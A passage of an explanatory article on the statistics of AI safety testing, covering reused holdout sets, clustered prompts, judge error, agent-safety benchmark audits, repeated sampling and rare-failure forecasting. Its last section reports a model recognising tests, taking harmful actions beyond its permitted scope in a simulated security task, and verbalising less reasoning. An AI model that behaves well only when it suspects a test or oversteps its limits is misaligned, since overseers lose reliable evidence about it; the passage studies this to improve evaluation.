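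| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

The worst rule had a false promotion rate of 20.7%, while REUSE had no false promotions. This made REUSE's record of progress more trustworthy, but on this task the simplest rule produced an equally good final system because its occasional bad steps did little lasting harm.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the correction for adaptive dependence. A rule that ignores this dependence and divides the error equally among the comparisons also made no false promotions. Its final improvement was much smaller than REUSE's, but REUSE benefited from a separate development set of 20,000 examples, which the agent used to build up and screen its changes before submitting only promising ones to the hidden test. When the agent submitted a candidate every round instead, REUSE made only one promotion per run on average, compared with about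 three in the main experiment.

In another trial, Sun and colleagues weakened the screening so that more poor candidates reached a hidden test of 10,000 examples. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no real improvement. A version that promoted every submission accepted six bad changes in ten runs. The hidden test is therefore useful when screening is weak.

REUSE can certify only modest improvements. In ten further runs with 2,000 test examples, the real improvement averaged 6.4 points, while the guaranteed minimum averaged 0.7. The guarantee also concerns improvement on one measure, so it doesn't establish that the final failure rate is low. A change that made an agent more accurate but less likely to refuse harmful requests could pass. Sun and colleagues leave controlling safety at the same time to future work.

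### What the developers give up

The table compares the procedures. All of them require that the hidden prompts be drawn independently and that the developers not read them.

| Procedure | What the developers learn | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | A rounded score after each clear improvement | The best score so far is accurate to order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ | Small improvements stay hidden |
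| Shaky Ladder | The same, with noise | The error shrinks like $n^{-2/5}$, apart from logarithms | Published scores are less exact |
| Reusable holdout | Confirmation of the open score, or a noisy correction | Every answer is accurate until the corrections run out | The proof needs a very large hidden set |
| Frontier Ladder | Noisy category scores for models that clearly improve some weighting | The best score so far is accurate under every permitted weighting | The number of prompts grows quickly with the number of categories |
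| REUSE | Which candidate replaced the current system, if any | With 95% probability, every promotion is a real improvement | The evidence required rises with each round and promotion |

The failures are the most useful product of a safety test. Developers who see only a 2% failure rate can't tell how serious the ten failures were, whether they all came from one kind of request, or whether the grader was wrong, so they can't design a precise fix.

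The best compromise is probably to keep two sets, one open and one hidden, as Thresholdout and the REUSE experiments do. Developers read every failure on the open set and use the hidden set only to check that their fixes work beyond the open one. In the Covertype experiment, the agent saw its error rates on 14 parts of the development data but no scores from the hidden test. This arrangement depends on the open set exposing the same weaknesses as the hidden one. If a model fails only on hidden prompts, developers know that something is wrong but can't tell what it is.

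If such a failure is dangerous enough, the evaluator should reveal it, even though doing so weakens the test set's statistical guarantee. Deleting the revealed prompts would not restore the guarantee, because the remaining prompts would be the ones the last model passed. The evaluator would need a fresh set to certify the repaired model.

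## What does a valid bound leave out?

Suppose a developer freezes a model, tests it once on 500 fresh prompts and sees no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%, and selection no longer affects it. But if an automated judge labels the responses, the bound applies only to the rate at which that judge would flag responses to prompts like the benchmark's. Let $R_{\text{judge}}$ be that rate, $R$ the true risk with every response labelled correctly, and $R_{\text{use}}$ the rate of unsafe responses in real use. Then

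$$R_{\text{use}}-\hat R_n=\underbrace{(R_{\text{use}}-R)}_{\text{benchmark differs from use}}+\underbrace{(R-R_{\text{judge}})}_{\text{judge error}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{judge}}-\hat R_n)}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

A larger sample or a smaller model class reduces only the sampling error. Judge error and the difference between the benchmark and actual use stay the same however many prompts the tester draws. Even the sampling error can be larger than the bound allows if the prompts are not independent.

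### Prompts that come in families

When a test produces some failures, the tester can see whether they cluster in families of related prompts. If $z_{ci}$ is the loss on prompt $i$ of family $c$, the *clustered standard error*, which Miller recommends for grouped questions, is essentially

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i(z_{ci}-\hat R_n)\Big)^2}.$$

Suppose the 500 prompts form 50 families of ten, and the model fails on ten prompts (2%), an average of 0.2 per family. If the ten failures fall in ten different families, the standard error is $\sqrt{10\times0.8^2+40\times0.2^2}/500$, or 0.57 points. If they all fall in one family, it is $\sqrt{9.8^2+49\times0.2^2}/500$, or 1.98 points. The ordinary formula, which assumes independent prompts, gives 0.63 points in both cases. With all the failures in one family, the test is only as precise as one with 50 independent prompts.

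This standard error, like the ordinary one, is zero when the test has no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate. With no failures in 500 prompts, the upper bound under this model depends on the correlation within families.

| Correlation within families of ten | Upper bound after no failures in 500 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60% |
| 0.1 | 0.85% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% |
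| 1 | 5.8% |

Testing one random prompt per family gives the same bound as the last row and requires no estimate of the correlation. For small evaluations, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the same model, because intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely in their simulations. They also advise treating each part of a large benchmark as a small evaluation.

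A test with no failures gives no information about the correlation, so the tester has to estimate it from other data. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this approach on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school arithmetic problem from a template. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points on 100 problems from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this coverage to 85%. Qiu then estimated the correlation from a separate set of questions and multiplied the widths of the ordinary intervals by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of variants per template and $\rho$ is the correlation, which raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. An interval of zero width stays at zero when multiplied,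 so a tester who sees no failures should put the estimated correlation into the beta-binomial model instead.

### When the judge is wrong

Most large safety tests use a language model as the judge. If the judge catches a share $s$ of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share $e$ of safe ones, then

$$R_{\text{judge}}=sR+e(1-R),\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{R_{\text{judge}}-e}{s-e}.$$

These errors don't average out, because the judge makes the same mistake on every similar response. For a true risk of 0.5%, a judge with $s=80\%$ and $e=1\%$ would report about 1.4%, and most of the responses it flagged would be safe.

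*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this correction and estimates $s$ and $e$ from responses that people have also labelled. Its intervals account for uncertainty in both sets of data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that the corrected figures can be unstable when the human-labelled set is small.

The labelled responses must also resemble the ones in the test. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) compared their judge with a human on 200 responses and found 80% agreement. Their figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 responses that the human considered safe, or 16%. But in the main experiment it flagged only 7.5% of one model's responses and 0.6% of another's, so the 16% can't apply there. The 200 responses were probably harder to judge than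 usual, and using them to correct the measured failure rates would make those rates negative.

Using several judges helps less than we might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families tended to make the same mistakes on a language-understanding task, so the panel gave about as much information as two independent judges would.

Selection makes judge error worse because it favors snapshots whose unsafe responses the judge misses. Suppose two snapshots both give unsafe responses to 5% of prompts. The judge catches 90% of the first snapshot's unsafe responses but only 40% of the second's, because the second usually opens with a refusal before complying. Their judged failure rates are 4.5% and 2%. The more prompts the developer uses, the more likely they are to select the second snapshot, although it is no safer. Uniform convergence still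 holds, since both scores accurately estimate what the judge would report.

People can partly fix this by labeling a random sample of the selected model's responses to fresh prompts. If they find nothing unsafe in 300 responses, the upper bound on the unsafe response rate is 1%, with no assumption about the automated judge. To claim a rate below 1% from a larger automated test, the developer would need evidence that the judge catches most of this model's failures.

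### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Even with accurate labels, a benchmark may measure the wrong thing. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues audited four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model identifies).

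A model that answers "unsafe" every time has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share $\pi$ of records that really are unsafe. Its F1 score is therefore

$$\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}=\frac{2\times0.527}{1.527}=0.690.$$

The constant answer beat five of the 21 real models with valid results, all of which could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly identified 97% of the safe records but had an F1 score of only 0.702. F1 is known to give no direct credit for recognising safe cases. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would score the constant answer at 0.5, the same as guessing.

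The audit also compared R-Judge with InjecAgent, which tests whether agents resist instructions hidden in the data they read, and AgentHarm, which tests whether they carry out harmful tasks. These benchmarks ranked the same 18 models very differently. In the table, all scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | R-Judge, safe records identified | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
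| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

The benchmarks can disagree and all still be valid because they test different behaviour, but a bound on one score is therefore little guide to the others. AgentHarm also gives an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models in the audit, had the highest AgentHarm score, and we can't tell from the score alone how much of that was refusal. A more capable successor that was equally willing to help with harmful tasks could do much worse.

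AgentHarm scores agreed fairly well with scores on a separate jailbreak test after adjustment for general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.72. However, the interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

### Failures that appear on repetition

Testing each prompt once gives an unbiased estimate of the true risk, even though responses vary. But it can't distinguish a model that always fails on 1% of prompts from one that fails 1% of the time on each prompt. A user who sent the second model the same request 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe response.

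Broadwater and Broadwater tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts. The unsafe rate was almost the same with five responses per prompt (7.50%) as with 150 (7.54%), but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. The shorter test therefore estimated the average rate accurately but missed about half of the prompts on which the longer test found failures.

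Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

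At this depth, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would by itself make about 63% of requests appear to fail. Olmo's low figure suggests that this judge raised false alarms much less often. If its false-alarm rate was similar for both models, false alarms could explain at most about 18 of Llama's 74 points.

In an earlier study, two models did worse on a longer safety test, but probably not because it was longer. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave the models safety scores of 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, based on three responses per prompt. With 100 responses to each of the same 90 prompts, the models failed 19.5% and 7.8% of the time. Part of the gap is due to scoring, since a response that neither refuses nor gives direct help earns half marks in the scores but counts as a full failure in the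 rates. On the original scale, the longer test still gives only about 0.88 and 0.92. Repetition can't change an expected average, so the rest of the gap probably comes from some other difference between the two tests, perhaps in the judging.

Extra responses are also a poor substitute for extra prompts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that if responses to the same prompt have correlation $\rho$, any number of them is worth at most $1/\rho$ independent observations. With a correlation of 0.5, 500 prompts are worth at most 1,000 independent observations, however many responses are sampled for each.

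Repeated testing is more useful for finding weak points, and testers can choose which prompts to repeat. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a predictor on the results of the five-response test and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. Repeated testing of the top 10% found 25% of the hidden failures.

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of responses needed in a different way, with *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This let them estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

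### Extrapolating to rare failures

Even very low failure rates matter in a popular service. A model that failed once in ten million requests would produce 100 unsafe responses a day if it received a billion requests a day. Certifying that rate directly would take about 30 million independent prompts without a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from smaller tests instead. They estimate a failure probability for each query, even if the query has never produced a failure, and study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Let $p_N$ be the failure probability that only one query in $N$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions

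$$-\ln p_N\approx C\,N^{-\beta}$$

when $N$ is large. Jones and colleagues fit the constants $C$ and $\beta$ to the ten highest failure probabilities in the test.

Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, one query in 10,000 will have a failure probability above $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 above $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably have shown no failures.

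Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They are useful as warnings, but they don't bound the risk. The method fits a line to ten data points, which makes the fit sensitive to chance, and it assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use.

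### From benchmark prompts to real requests

That assumption is hard to justify for a typical benchmark. If no kind of request is more than $w$ times as common in use as in the benchmark, then $R_{\text{use}}\le wR$. With $w=10$, a 0.6% bound on the benchmark becomes a 6% bound in use. But if users send some kind of request that the benchmark never includes, no finite $w$ exists and, as Kaur points out, a clean test places no limit on failures in use.

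Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

Small changes in a request's wording can also change how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated failure probability of the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million on the original wording to 19% on the worst rewording. A benchmark that contains only the original wording would miss this, even with thousands of responses.

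Collecting prompts from real use reduces this problem if the tester samples them at random and keeps the sample up to date. To track a failure rate over time, the tester also has to keep the same sampling method, since new prompts may be harder than the old ones.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Even prompts copied exactly from real use would then give a misleading score if something else about the test showed that it was a test.

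More prompts don't solve this, because all the responses may depend on a single judgement by the model about its situation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. If it is unsafe, it has a 90% chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout, and otherwise it will certainly fail somewhere. A safe model always passes. After a clean test, the chance that the model is unsafe is still

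$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9}\approx9.1\%.$$

The result would be the same with 500 prompts or 5 million. Reducing the number of candidate models wouldn't help either, since the problem arises even with one model chosen in advance.

This became a practical concern in 2026. According to the AI publication Transformer, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it might be in a test. Apollo Research tested Astra independently and concluded that, because of this, the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

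The UK AI Security Institute's findings show that when a model suspects it is being tested, the results can also understate its safety. In a simulated security task, Astra took harmful actions outside its permitted scope, often while considering that the environment might be simulated. It might have behaved better if it had believed the setting was real. But the institute noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits.

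Tests that closely resemble real work should help if they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. If the chance of recognition in the example fell from 90% to 20%, a clean test would reduce the chance that the model is unsafe to 2.2%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. With so many tasks, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the tasks are much closer to real use than a list of harmful requests. But the overview doesn't report how often either model recognised the simulation, and if Astra recognised it more often, that could explain part of the difference. Counting how often each model mentions being tested would only partly answer this, because Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier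 models did.
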